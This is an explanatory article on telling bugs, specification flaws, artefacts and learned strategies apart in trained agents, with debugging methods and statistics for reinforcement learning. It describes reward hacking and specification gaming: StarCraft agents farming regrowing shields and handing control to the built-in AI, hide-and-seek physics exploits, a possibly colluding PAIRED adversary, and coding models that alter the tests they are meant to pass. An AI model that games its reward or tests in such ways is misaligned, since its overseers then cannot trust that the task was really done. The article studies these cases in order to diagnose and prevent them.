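# How to tell bugs, specification flaws and genuine strategy apart in trained agents

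## What is being diagnosed when a trained agent surprises its makers?

A trained agent is a computer program that has learned how to act from trial and error or from examples, instead of following instructions written for each situation. Such programs play games, set prices, steer robots and, now that language models can use software tools, do a good deal of programming. They also do things nobody expected, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects 26 such stories from the work of more than 100 researchers. The cause of a surprise may be a mistake in the program, a badly specified task, a setting that everyone thought harmless, or a working strategy that the agent has learned. Social scientists who build simulated societies have struggled for decades with a similar problem, and some of their methods apply here.

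### How an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent is the program that makes the choices, and the environment is everything it acts on, including the simulator, its rules and the software around it. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is a table in small problems and a neural network in large ones. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, using only the rewards and no record of which actions were right.

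Picture a corridor of six squares, with a robot on the second square from the left. A small parcel worth 1 point lies at the left end, one step away. A large parcel worth 2 points lies at the right end, four steps away. The attempt, or episode, ends when the robot reaches either parcel. What the robot should do depends on how much a later reward counts against an earlier one, and designers fix this with a number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ. Training tries to raise the return,

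G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and so on. Turning left gives a return of 1. Going right gives 2γ³, because three steps pass without reward before the fourth one pays. With γ = 0.9 that comes to 1.458, so right is better; with γ = 0.7 it comes to 0.686, so left is better. The switch happens at about 0.79.

At the start the robot has no information about any of this. In one common method, Q-learning, it keeps an estimate of the return for each move on each square where it can still move (eight numbers here), and after every step it corrects the estimate it has just used:

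new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate on the next square − old estimate),

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Knowledge of the large parcel spreads backwards along the corridor. With γ = 0.9 the estimate for the last step settles at 2, the one before it at 1.8, then 1.62, then 1.458. But the robot has to get there first. If all the estimates start at zero and the robot breaks ties at random, its first episode is a random walk, and four times in five that walk ends at the small parcel. The left turn then has a positive estimate and the right turn has none, so a robot that always takes the best-looking move will turn left for ever. Designers therefore make the agent explore, for instance by choosing a random move one time in ten.

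When a second learning robot is added to the corridor, the first robot's environment includes a policy that keeps changing. The first robot can earn 2 points for the large parcel only if the second has not already taken it. If the second robot starts nearer to that parcel and always reaches it first, turning left becomes the first robot's best response, which is the policy that earns the most given the other robots' policies. Nobody designed this division of the parcels, and it may not last as either robot keeps learning.

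The same vocabulary applies to language models, which are networks that produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the terms map. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The environment only appends the token, so all the randomness is in the model's choices. Reward usually arrives once, at the end, and the discount factor is commonly 1. The reward may come from a second model trained on people's preferences, from a fixed check such as a software test, or from a language model acting as judge. Before reinforcement learning, the model has normally been trained to predict a huge body of text and then to copy example answers. A surprising habit can therefore come from the text the model imitated rather than from any reward.

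In the usual set-up for language-model agents, which *Look Before You Leap* (2026) formalises, the agent receives a goal in ordinary language, and each action depends on that goal and on everything the agent has observed and done so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes arrangements in which language models supply the environment's responses or the reward. In those cases, the cause of an odd episode may lie in one of these other models rather than in the agent being diagnosed.

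### Why builders of simulated societies met the problem early

An agent-based model is a simulation in which the modeller specifies each individual and its interactions, then observes what the group does. Gallagher and Bryson (2017), in *Agent-based Modelling*, give the example of Craig Reynolds's simulated birds of 1987. Each bird follows three rules: steer away from a neighbour that is too close, match the average direction of nearby birds, and move towards their average position. Flocks form even though no rule mentions them. The number of flocks depends on how far each bird can see, so moderate sight can produce several flocks while very long sight can produce a single one.

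*Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (Axelrod, 1997) describes a still older model, Thomas Schelling's simulation of housing, in which a family moves only if more than a third of its immediate neighbours are of a different type. The families start in random places and are all fairly tolerant, yet the neighbourhoods become very segregated. Gallagher and Bryson describe the version that Schelling ran by hand, with pennies and dimes on graph paper. They give the threshold as a majority, but also report segregation.

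*Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) quotes the political scientist Axelrod, who wrote that an unexpected result may reflect "a mistake in the programming, or a surprising consequence of the model itself". One of Axelrod's own models produced a result so counterintuitive that only careful analysis could rule out a bug. Axelrod adds that confirming a program is correct often takes substantially more work than writing it.

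Two features of these models make them hard to check. First, the modeller has no known correct result to compare the output with. Galán and colleagues remark that if people knew in advance what a simulation would do, there would be little point in running it. The results are often very hard to deduce when many adaptive agents interact under nonlinear rules. Second, group-level patterns often survive when individual agents malfunction, a point Galán and colleagues take from a 1994 article by Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein. A flock still looks like a flock if a few birds are following the wrong rule, so the bug stays hidden. Groups of trained agents plausibly share both features.

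### Four causes

Suppose the trained robot in the corridor turns left and picks up the small parcel when its makers expected it to fetch the large one. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

A bug is code that does something other than what its author meant it to do. For example, a programmer might mean to give 2 points on the sixth square, but the loop that assigns rewards stops at the fifth. Galán and colleagues call any mismatch between a model and what its developer believes they have built an error. Nobody can therefore find an error by reading the code alone. A program that replaces 2 + 2 with 5 is correct if that is what the programmer wanted. They also give the example of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2, which comes out slightly below zero on standard computers. This is an error if the developer intended exact arithmetic, but correct if they intended the usual machine approximation.

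A specification flaw is a reward, rule or instruction that works as written but does not express what its designers wanted. Here they wanted the large parcel but gave 1 point for any parcel. With γ = 0.9, the left turn then returns 1 and the right turn 0.729, and the robot does what the reward favours. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. It counts the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the specification. It also places a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo on the same spectrum as a robot arm that flipped over a block it should have stacked, and says there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. Both were unexpected ways of scoring well, and they differ in whether they gave the designers what they wanted.

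The distinction between an agent's failure and a flawed specification is less clear with language-model agents, because users expect them to make up for loose wording. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 working sessions, separates cases in which the agent did not follow the developer's explicit instructions from cases in which it did not grasp what the developer meant beyond the literal words. The second kind of failure can also be seen as an incomplete instruction.

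An artefact is a result produced by an assumption or setting that researchers wrongly took to be incidental. In the corridor, that setting might be a discount factor of 0.7, copied from an earlier project. The code and the reward are both correct, but a researcher who reports that robots trained this way prefer small parcels has mistaken the cause. Galán and colleagues distinguish a model's core assumptions, which matter to its purpose, from accessory ones, which are included only because the program will not run without them. For example, if a modeller believes that square grid cells are just a convenience, and the result vanishes with hexagonal cells, the result was an artefact. They note that it stops being an artefact once somebody discovers this, because the mistake was in the belief about which assumptions mattered.

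A genuine strategy is behaviour that the agent produces because of its consequences, and that changes when those consequences change. We can test for this in the corridor by raising the large parcel's worth from 2 points to 20 and training again. A robot that explored both ends and turned left because γ was 0.7 will now go right, since the large parcel's discounted value is now 20 × 0.343 = 6.86. The robot that stumbled on the small parcel and never explored will keep turning left whatever is at the other end, although the two robots behave identically on the original task.

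Bugs and specification flaws are thus defined by what people intended, and artefacts by what people believed. Only "strategy" describes the agent itself. The four labels can therefore overlap. For example, a left turn can pass the test for a strategy and still result from a badly written reward.

### Where each fault gets in

Modellers distinguish verification, which checks that a program does what its author intended, from validation, which checks that a model represents the thing it is meant to explain. Galán and colleagues consider a model valid to the extent that it is accurate enough for its intended use. A program can pass verification and fail validation. They allow that the reverse can also happen, and that a model with a mistake in it may still be useful. For a trained agent, the closest equivalent to a failed validation is a reward that the code computes correctly but that represents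 the wrong goal.

Galán and colleagues divide the building of a model into four roles, though one person may well fill several. The first has the idea, the second turns it into a formal model, the third turns that into a version a computer can execute, and the fourth writes the code. They describe which fault can enter at each point and add a warning about interpreting the results. The table sets their account beside the nearest equivalents for a trained agent, which they did not propose.

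| Stage | Errors | Artefacts | Equivalent for a trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea, in ordinary language | The next person misunderstands it | None, since it holds only essentials | What the designers want done |
| Formal model | Unlikely, if the specification is in formal language | One arbitrary choice of who counts as a neighbour drives the result | Reward, observations, permitted actions, discount factor |
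| Executable version | The specification demands exact arithmetic and the machine approximates | The choice of random-number generator drives the result | Learning algorithm, exploration rate, random seed |
| Code | A loop skips some of the agents | None, since the programmer makes no assumptions of their own | Simulator and training program |
| Run and interpretation | A one-in-a-thousand outcome passes for typical | Outside their scheme | A single training run passes for typical |

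This scheme has no separate category for specification flaws. Some would count as errors, because the formal model misstates the idea. Others are failures of validity, because the idea itself left out something the designers cared about but had never put into words. For trained agents, the category needs its own name, because training searches for any behavior the reward permits and so tends to find these flaws.

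Galán and colleagues point out that a paper usually describes the formal model, while the results come from the executable version and its code. A reader who checks the description for mistakes is therefore not checking the program that produced the results.

### What hangs on the answer

Each cause needs a different response. A bug requires correcting the code. A specification flaw requires a better reward or instruction, and usually retraining. An artefact may require no change to the agent, only a narrower claim about it. If the behaviour is a genuine strategy, the designers have to change the incentives, change the training, or keep the agent out of situations where the strategy does harm.

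Mistaking a strategy for a bug is harmful, and so is the reverse. If engineers dismiss a strategy as a bug and block only the route the agent used, the incentive remains, and after more training the agent may find another route, perhaps a less visible one. Researchers who mistake an artefact for a strategy may set regulators looking for collusion among pricing programs that had merely stopped exploring, or persuade the public that a language model is trying to preserve itself when it was following an ambiguous instruction. People still disagree about whether either of these things has happened.

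The experience of agent-based modellers helps here up to a point. Modellers write their agents' rules, so when Schelling's coins segregate, they already know the rule that moves each coin, and the open question is how that rule produces the pattern. The makers of a trained agent write the environment, the reward and the learning algorithm. Training then produces the rules the agent acts on, and somebody has to discover them. Some agent-based models also contain agents that learn, and Galán and colleagues cite one team that tried three learning algorithms in the same model. But the learning rule in such models is typically simple, and the behaviour of a large neural network is much further removed from what people wrote.

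For Galán and colleagues, an error is a departure from somebody's intention. Nobody intended any particular setting of a network's weights, so engineers cannot check the weights for errors in this sense. They can verify the simulator, the reward code and the training program, but all three may be flawless while the policy remains unexplained. In the corridor example, they could read the policy from its eight numbers. A language model has billions, and investigators mostly have to work out its rules from experiments on its behaviour.

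## Can one behaviour be a bug, a specification flaw and a strategy at once?

One behaviour can be all three, because an agent can learn to exploit a mistake in what people built. Two episodes from one research project illustrate this. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned the computer game StarCraft II into a set of small battles for testing teams of learning agents. Each agent controls one soldier, sees only what is near it, and fights an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. The agents aim to win as many battles as possible, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

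### Regrowing shields and an open border

To guide the agents, the designers rewarded them for damage along the way. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, gives the formula. The reward at each step is the number of health and shield points the enemy loses, divided by the enemy's starting total plus any bonuses, and multiplied by 20. A team that wipes out the enemy should therefore collect 20 in total. But the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that regrow when they aren't being hit. If a single enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, then killing it outright earns 20, ignoring bonuses. Stripping the shield, letting it refill and then killing the enemy earns 200/150 × 20, or about 26.7. Mikayel Samvelyan recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that the agents did this in a cycle, and spared enemies they could have killed.

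The other episode happened in training without these damage rewards. Rewards were rising, and the researchers assumed that their agents were learning to fight until they watched the battles. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's designers, recalls that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the soldiers and did the fighting. Since the same AI commanded the enemy, leaving presumably set that program against itself, which in an even match gives much better odds than an untrained team has.

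In both episodes somebody had left a gap, and the agents earned more reward by using it. Whether they used it because of the reward is harder to establish than the stories suggest. A team that merely fails to concentrate its fire will also leave damaged enemies alone, and their shields will also grow back. To tell clumsiness from strategy, one could reward only lost health, not lost shields, and train again. If the team had been farming the shields, it should stop, whereas a clumsy team would carry on as before. *AI Finds A Way* describes no such test, so Samvelyan's explanation rests on how well the behaviour fits the incentive.

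### Two questions and a grid

To classify a behaviour, we need to find out where the fault lies, if there is one, and what the agent has learned. A fault in the code is a bug, while a fault in the reward or the environment's rules is a specification flaw. The agent may have learned a response to consequences, a fixed habit or nothing useful.

Habits are easy to overlook because an agent can win by habit. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Moalla and colleagues (2022) trained StarCraft agents that could observe only the time step and their own identity number, not the enemy. In several scenarios these agents won about as often as agents that could see the enemy, and they failed to learn anything useful in only four. The benchmark always started a given battle with the same soldiers in the same places, so a memorised sequence of orders was often enough. Retraining under new payoffs would probably produce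 a new sequence, so the learning process responds to consequences, but the finished policy repeats the same sequence whatever the enemy does.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments, retold in *AI Finds A Way*, provide better evidence that agents respond to each other. Two teams played in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. In the first version the playground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. After the researchers prevented this, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to climb over with ramps. Later the seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them to the hiders' shelter. The hiders got rid of ramps by shoving them into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the outer wall. One team's new tactics kept changing what worked for the other, and the other's behaviour changed in response.

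*AI Finds A Way* treats both surfing and vanishing ramps as exploits of bugs in the physics simulator, but they differ under the previous section's definition of a bug. Surfing worked because agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. The simulator computed that force as instructed, and the game's designers had overlooked what it allowed. A ramp passing through a solid wall looks much more like code doing something its author did not intend.

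The ramp trick also fits all three labels in the title. It was a bug in the physics engine, unless the engine's author had knowingly accepted such leaks as a trade-off of approximate physics. It was a specification flaw in the game, because the designers assumed that walls were solid. It was also a strategy for the hiders, since seekers need ramps. Within one piece of code by one author, a behaviour can't be both a bug and a specification flaw, because a specification flaw requires that the code works as written. It can be both when one team builds on another team's software.

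Move 37 belongs at the other end of the grid, as a strategy that involved no bug or specification flaw. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, although players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The designers wanted a program that won at Go, and the move helped it win. One victory is weak evidence that a single move was good, but human players have since improved by studying AlphaGo's unconventional ideas, according to research cited in *AI Finds A Way*.

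PAIRED is the least settled case. In this 2020 training method, one agent, the adversary, designs levels that two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt. The adversary and the antagonist both earn the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, and the protagonist learns to shrink that gap. The gap is used as an estimate of regret, the difference between the best possible score and the score an agent gets. The adversary should therefore design levels that are hard for the protagonist but solvable.

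The researchers then tried PAIRED on a robot-control task in which the adversary could change a joint's resistance during an attempt, and training failed. The adversary appeared to use noticeably stronger forces on the protagonist than on the antagonist. If so, the two agents were no longer attempting the same task, and the gap between their scores no longer measured regret. Nobody fully established how the adversary told the agents apart. They may have come to occupy different positions, so the adversary could identify them by position alone, and the antagonist may even have learned to return to positions the adversary could recognise. *AI Finds A Way* calls the episode collusion. But an adversary could have produced the same gap by pushing harder in some positions than in others, without any information about which agent was there.

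*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), the predecessor of *AI Finds A Way*, describes three older cases that help to fill the grid. It covers evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best of many candidate designs, copy them with random changes and repeat. In the first case, a change to the simulator had disabled a simulated robot arm's main motor, and the arm took five times as long as before to learn to reach a target. It got there by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. In the second, a program solved a logic problem with what seemed to be too few rules. The researchers expected a bug in the scoring, but they tested every possible input and the program was right. It relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules. In the third, a swimming creature had a tiny fin that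 did nothing. The fin was the remnant of a block that had got in the way, because the algorithm could shrink body parts but never delete them.

| Where the fault lies | Response to consequences | Fixed habit | Nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Robot arm with a dead motor; ramps forced through walls | – | – |
| Reward | Shields left to regrow; probably the PAIRED adversary | – | The PAIRED protagonist |
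| Environment | Leaving the controllable area; running away for ever; surfing on boxes | StarCraft orders that depend only on the clock | – |
| Nowhere | Move 37; the program with too few rules | The corridor robot that never explored | The leftover fin |

The table has no row for artefacts, because the mistake is in what a researcher believes. The fin would become an artefact if somebody published it as an adaptation for swimming. "Nowhere" means only that the code, reward and environment are sound. But training may still have stopped short, as it did for the corridor robot.

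### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Researchers have two established terms for the upper left of this grid, but neither distinguishes between its rows. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming to cover the environment as well as the reward, and they include simulator bugs. In their example, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They consider the bug secondary to the designers' assumption that the simulated physics was correct. A designer in the real world, they argue, could just as easily assume that a city's traffic software has no security holes. They add that gaming is a good sign when the only aim is to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given score. Whether gaming is a fault therefore depends on what the agent is for.

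Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the other term a mathematical definition. Let J₁(π) be the return that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

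A pair of measures is hackable if switching policies can raise the score on one while lowering it on the other. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, let J₁ come from the reward the designers wanted and J₂ from the reward they wrote, which gave 1 point for either parcel. Turning left returns 1 under both. Going right returns 1.458 under J₁ but 0.729 under J₂, so the pair is hackable. Suppose instead that the designers wrote the right reward but a bug left the sixth square without a reward. Going right then returns 0 under the faulty code, so the pair is again hackable. The definition therefore does not distinguish a bug from a specification flaw. It excludes the robot that turned left because γ was 0.7, since the written and intended rewards were the same in that case.

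It is also a very demanding standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Outside those two cases, some small change of policy will raise one reward's sum and lower the other's. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies can allow some imperfect rewards to be safe. For example, a robot that should clean three equally important rooms, but earns points for only two, can never gain points by cleaning worse. If it earns points for only one room, it can gain points by cleaning that room alone instead of the other two.

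*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the canonical definition and repeats the warning about its strictness. Many researchers use the term more loosely. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, applies it to models that exploit unintended shortcuts to earn a high reward without learning the desired behaviour, such as coding models that alter the tests they are supposed to pass. This usage describes what a model has learned, whereas Skalse and colleagues define a relation between two reward functions, which can hold before anyone trains an agent. A proof that a reward is hackable therefore does not show that a particular odd behaviour is a hack.

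### Does the category describe the cause or the repair?

*AI Finds A Way* classifies the regrowing shields as a reward flaw and the StarCraft exit as a weakness of the environment. It gives the StarCraft exit that label because the designers fixed the problem by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. If they had instead penalised the agents whenever it took over, the same behaviour would have counted as a reward flaw. The runaway hiders are harder to classify, because the researchers both added walls and penalised straying. *AI Finds A Way* says this case could have gone under either heading, and calls the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy".

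If the category depends on which repair was made, it seems to describe only the repair. The reason the agents left the battlefield cannot depend on how an engineer later stopped them. Reward and environment also act on the agent jointly. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, and an untrained team wins 20 battles in 100 by fighting and 50 in 100 by leaving. A penalty of 0.4 for leaving cuts its expected value from 0.5 to 0.1, below the 0.2 for fighting. Closing the border cuts it to zero. Either change removes the incentive, and nothing in the agent's experience before the repair identifies one as the real cure. Skalse and colleagues make a related point about reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor. Others separate tampering from ordinary gaming, but Skalse and colleagues find the line "somewhat imprecise", because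 a reward function could in principle forbid all tampering if the state records its effects. By the same reasoning, almost any exploitable flaw in an environment can be redescribed as a missing penalty.

The best reply is to compare each part of the system with what its designers wanted from that part. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted an independent learning agent to control each soldier, and a handover to the built-in AI breaks that rule. They also wanted the agents to win, and this experiment rewarded winning. The environment was therefore at fault, even if the designers had chosen to patch it with a penalty. In the shield case, the reward was at fault. The shields regrew as they do in the ordinary game, but the agents were rewarded for damage when the designers wanted victories. Switching off regrowth would have stopped the behaviour but left a bad reward in place. The two repairs of the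 exit also differ in effect, because with the same 0.4 penalty, a team that wins only 5 battles in 100 by fighting would still do better by leaving.

This reply is right for most of the cases, and it implies that the counterfactual in *AI Finds A Way* is wrong about the StarCraft exit. PAIRED supports it too, since *AI Finds A Way* classifies that case under rewards despite reporting no repair. But the reply assumes that the designers had a view about each part beforehand. Nobody seems to have decided whether the hide-and-seek playground had an edge until the hiders ran off it. In such a case, the repair settles what the specification is, and the category can record only that repair. Designers can also easily revise their account of what they intended once they have seen the results. The published description of the StarCraft benchmark presumably dates from after the first experiments, when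 its designers already knew what they needed to rule out. Writing down what each part is for before training starts, and recording the fault and the fix separately, would help engineers diagnose a cause later.

### How the stories were chosen

Nearly all the cases in the grid come from two collections of anecdotes, and neither is a representative sample. Lehman and colleagues wrote to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and selected 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. The organisers of *AI Finds A Way* asked for stories about AI that had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Their examples were reward hacking, environment loopholes and goal misgeneralization, in which an agent carries the wrong goal into new situations. They also directly approached some researchers they expected to have a good story. Sixteen of the published stories are new, and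 ten were already public.

This probably explains why the left-hand column of the grid is so full. An agent that finds a loophole makes a good story, whereas people fix and forget one that learns nothing or fails because of a dull indexing error. Journal articles leave out such cases because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers conventionally report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others.

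The collections also don't count the training runs or surprises from which their examples were chosen. Both describe surprising behaviour as common, and practitioners may well be right about that, but selected examples can't show what share of training runs end in a surprise, what share of surprises are bugs, or whether exploits are becoming more frequent. Krakovna and colleagues expect better algorithms to find loopholes that weaker ones miss. One agent in the game NetHack did find a way to hallucinate its goal that earlier methods had not, but a single case doesn't establish a trend. Many of the accounts are also recollections, written years later by people who had already settled on an explanation.

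Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. Such a survey would supply part of the missing denominator, though it would rely on self-reports. It would also count surprises without sorting them by cause, unless the researchers had checked whether each one came from a bug before fixing it.

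## How do researchers check for a plain bug?

In 2024 Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk were working with an agent that plays NetHack, a 1980s dungeon game displayed in text characters. The agent had reliably scored about 5,000 points, but one day its score fell to about 3,000 and stayed there. The researchers tried an older version of their code, a backup of the whole software environment, and an earlier version of the library that runs calculations on graphics cards, but the score didn't recover. When they asked Jens Tuyls, who had trained the original agent, Tuyls suggested that there was probably a full moon. Cupiał told the story online, and Ars Technica reported it.

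NetHack reads the date from the computer's clock. According to NetHack Wiki's *Time*, a full moon raises the player's basic luck by one, usually puts werewolves and similar creatures in their animal form, and displays a message about the moon. NetHack checks the date only when a player starts or restores a game. When the researchers changed the clock and ran the agent again, the score returned to about 5,000. Their rollbacks had failed because restoring files from a backup doesn't change the date.

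The learning code had no bug, and NetHack's developers had put the moon in on purpose. The low score was an artefact of the date, a setting the researchers had assumed didn't matter. If they had changed their training method that same day, they might have reported that the change made the agent 40% worse.

It is odd that extra luck would hurt the agent. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes further training of Tuyls's agent, which had first learned by copying the moves in recorded games. An agent that learned this way may well play badly when it meets a message or a situation that was rare in the recordings. But changing the clock shows only that the date mattered. To find out which of the moon's effects hurt the agent's play, researchers would have to switch them off separately, for instance by hiding the message and keeping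 the luck.

Changing the clock was a much better test than waiting would have been. NetHack's full moon lasts three or four days, so anyone who rewrote code on the last evening would have seen the score recover the next morning and credited the new code.

### Why a faulty agent still learns

A mistake in ordinary software often stops the program or produces a plainly wrong answer, but a training program with a mistake usually keeps running, and the agent still learns something. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. An agent learning to balance a pole on a moving cart had stopped improving at a mediocre score because the programmer had forgotten to make it explore. The same omission can leave the corridor robot turning left forever. A hard task or an unlucky run could have produced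 the same score.

Nikanjam and colleagues read 761 forum posts and bug reports. They set aside ordinary programming errors, and ended up with 27 faults peculiar to deep reinforcement learning, which they sorted into eleven types under four headings:

- **Interacting with the environment:** for example, the program fails to notice that an episode has ended.
- **Exploring:** the agent never tries random moves, or tries too many or too few.
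- **Updating the networks:** the program uses the wrong update rule, or updates the wrong network. This is the largest group.
- **The output layer:** for example, the network squeezes its outputs into a fixed range when it should be estimating rewards of any size.

They then asked 210 practitioners whether they had encountered these faults, but only 19 replied. Of those 19, 89% had seen missing exploration, and 63% rated it both serious and hard to deal with. Even the least familiar fault, failing to advance the environment to its next state, had happened to 37%.

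Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *muPRL*, extended this list after examining 2,787 posts and code records, focusing mostly on people who use ready-made learning software. They added faults in the reward function and faults that appear after training, such as forcing an agent to act predictably when it had learned a partly random policy. In several of these additions the code does what its author meant, so they are not bugs. A reward that ignores part of what the agent can do is a specification flaw, and a badly chosen discount factor is a poor setting. The cases were also hard to sort. Two people labelled each one, and their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.546 before they discussed their differences and 0.926 afterwards.

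Neither list shows how common each fault is in practice. Both teams kept only forum questions with an accepted answer, so mistakes that nobody noticed or could explain were unlikely to be included.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting faults on purpose. In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) put eleven kinds of fault, one of them in two versions, into working training programs. They used three learning algorithms and two standard tasks, balancing the pole and landing a small spacecraft. For each combination they trained 20 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. They compared the faulty agents' scores with those of 20 healthy ones.

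Some faults barely lowered the agent's score. One of them gave the agent its previous observation and reward, instead of the current ones, at every step of training. With the PPO algorithm on the pole task, the faulty agent scored at least 90% as much as its healthy counterpart in all 20 comparisons. Adding random noise to every reward did no more harm than this fault. All the healthy agents had reached the task's maximum of 500 points, and on a task this easy an agent can learn well even from bad data.

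Other faults showed up in only some comparisons. In the spacecraft task, with the A2C algorithm, failing to record the end of an episode pushed the score below the 90% line in 9 of 20 comparisons. An engineer who trained one faulty agent and one healthy one would therefore have been slightly more likely to miss the fault than to see it. Some faulty agents beat healthy ones that started from an unlucky seed.

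The number of faults detected also depended on the statistical rule. For PPO on the pole task, counting a fault as detected when at least 80% of comparisons fell below the line identified 6 of the 12 variants. A test on the whole set of scores, which required both statistical significance and a difference of at least half a standard deviation, identified 8. A third rule, which required faulty agents to differ from healthy ones more than healthy ones differed from each other, identified 10.

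### From watching the agent to checking the clock

Researchers should watch the agent first, because doing so takes little effort. The StarCraft researchers learned that their soldiers were leaving the battlefield only when they looked at the battles. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that some entries in a NetHack competition ended their games early once they had passed a certain score, while others stayed on the top levels of the dungeon. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* explains that new monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can keep earning points on the easy levels without getting any closer to winning.

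Agents with equal scores can also behave quite differently. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, cite an experiment in which a controller that could only switch fully on or fully off scored as well as conventional controllers, though such jerky control could damage a real machine. When the score is good but the behaviour is wrong, engineers should suspect the reward or the environment first. When the agent seems to ignore what is in front of it, they should check the observations it receives, although it may instead have memorised a sequence of moves, as some StarCraft agents did.

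Next, the engineer replays the odd episode from the same seed. The same seed, code and inputs should give the same episode, move for move. If the replay matches, the engineer can stop at the strange action and inspect what the agent received just before it. An exact replay doesn't show that the code is correct, because most bugs will recur too. If the two runs differ, something outside the engineer's control is affecting them, such as a second random-number generator that nobody seeded, parallel processes that finish in a different order, or the date. The first difference between the two recordings is the best clue. In the NetHack case, a game from an ordinary day and a game from the full moon should have differed at the opening message.

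Replaying with a frozen policy, which is a trained policy with learning switched off, helps researchers check for a bug. If the policy scored well last week and scores badly today, the learning algorithm can't have caused the change.

Replaying one seed shows what happened in one run. To find out whether a change in the code or the settings made agents worse in general, researchers have to train many agents from different seeds. Running one trained agent through a thousand games is no substitute, since that measures the luck of the games and leaves out the luck of the training. How many agents they need depends on how much the scores vary. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

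n ≈ 16 × (σ/d)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between training runs and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. In Tambon and colleagues' results, healthy PPO agents landed the spacecraft with an average score of 262 and a standard deviation of 16. Detecting a 10% drop there takes about six agents in each group. On the pole task, agents trained with DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, averaged 414 with a standard deviation of 143. Detecting a 10% drop there would take nearly 200.

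Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, trace the warning about small numbers of runs to Henderson and colleagues (2018), and the advice to report a range of uncertainty to Agarwal and colleagues (2021). The bootstrap is one way to get such a range. Given 20 scores, for example, a computer draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the range. *Katakomba* (2023) recommends Agarwal and colleagues' methods for NetHack in particular, where scores are unusually spread out.

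Rachum and colleagues' plan fairly represents careful current practice. They will run a pilot to measure the variation, use it to choose the number of repeats, with a minimum of six, and report intervals around the averages. If the interval for the difference between two groups excludes zero, chance variation between random seeds is unlikely to explain the difference, but the cause may still be a bug, a setting or something else. If the interval includes zero, the experiment has not shown a difference, though a small one may well exist.

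A tiny task with a known answer can narrow down the cause much further. The corridor from the first section is small enough that we can work out what the robot's estimates should be on its starting square. γ is 0.9 unless the table gives another value.

| Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.458 | Everything works, and the robot goes right |
| 1 | 0.729 | Both parcels pay 1 point, because somebody wrote the reward that way or because the code cuts large rewards down to 1 |
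| 1 | 0.686 | γ is 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | The code gives no reward on the sixth square, or the robot has never reached it |
| 10 | 8.02 | The program does not record that the episode has ended |

In every row but the first, the robot turns left. Someone who only watched it could not tell these cases apart, but the numbers distinguish most of them. A researcher could identify the case in the fourth row by checking a list of the squares the robot has visited, and the case in the second by reading the written reward.

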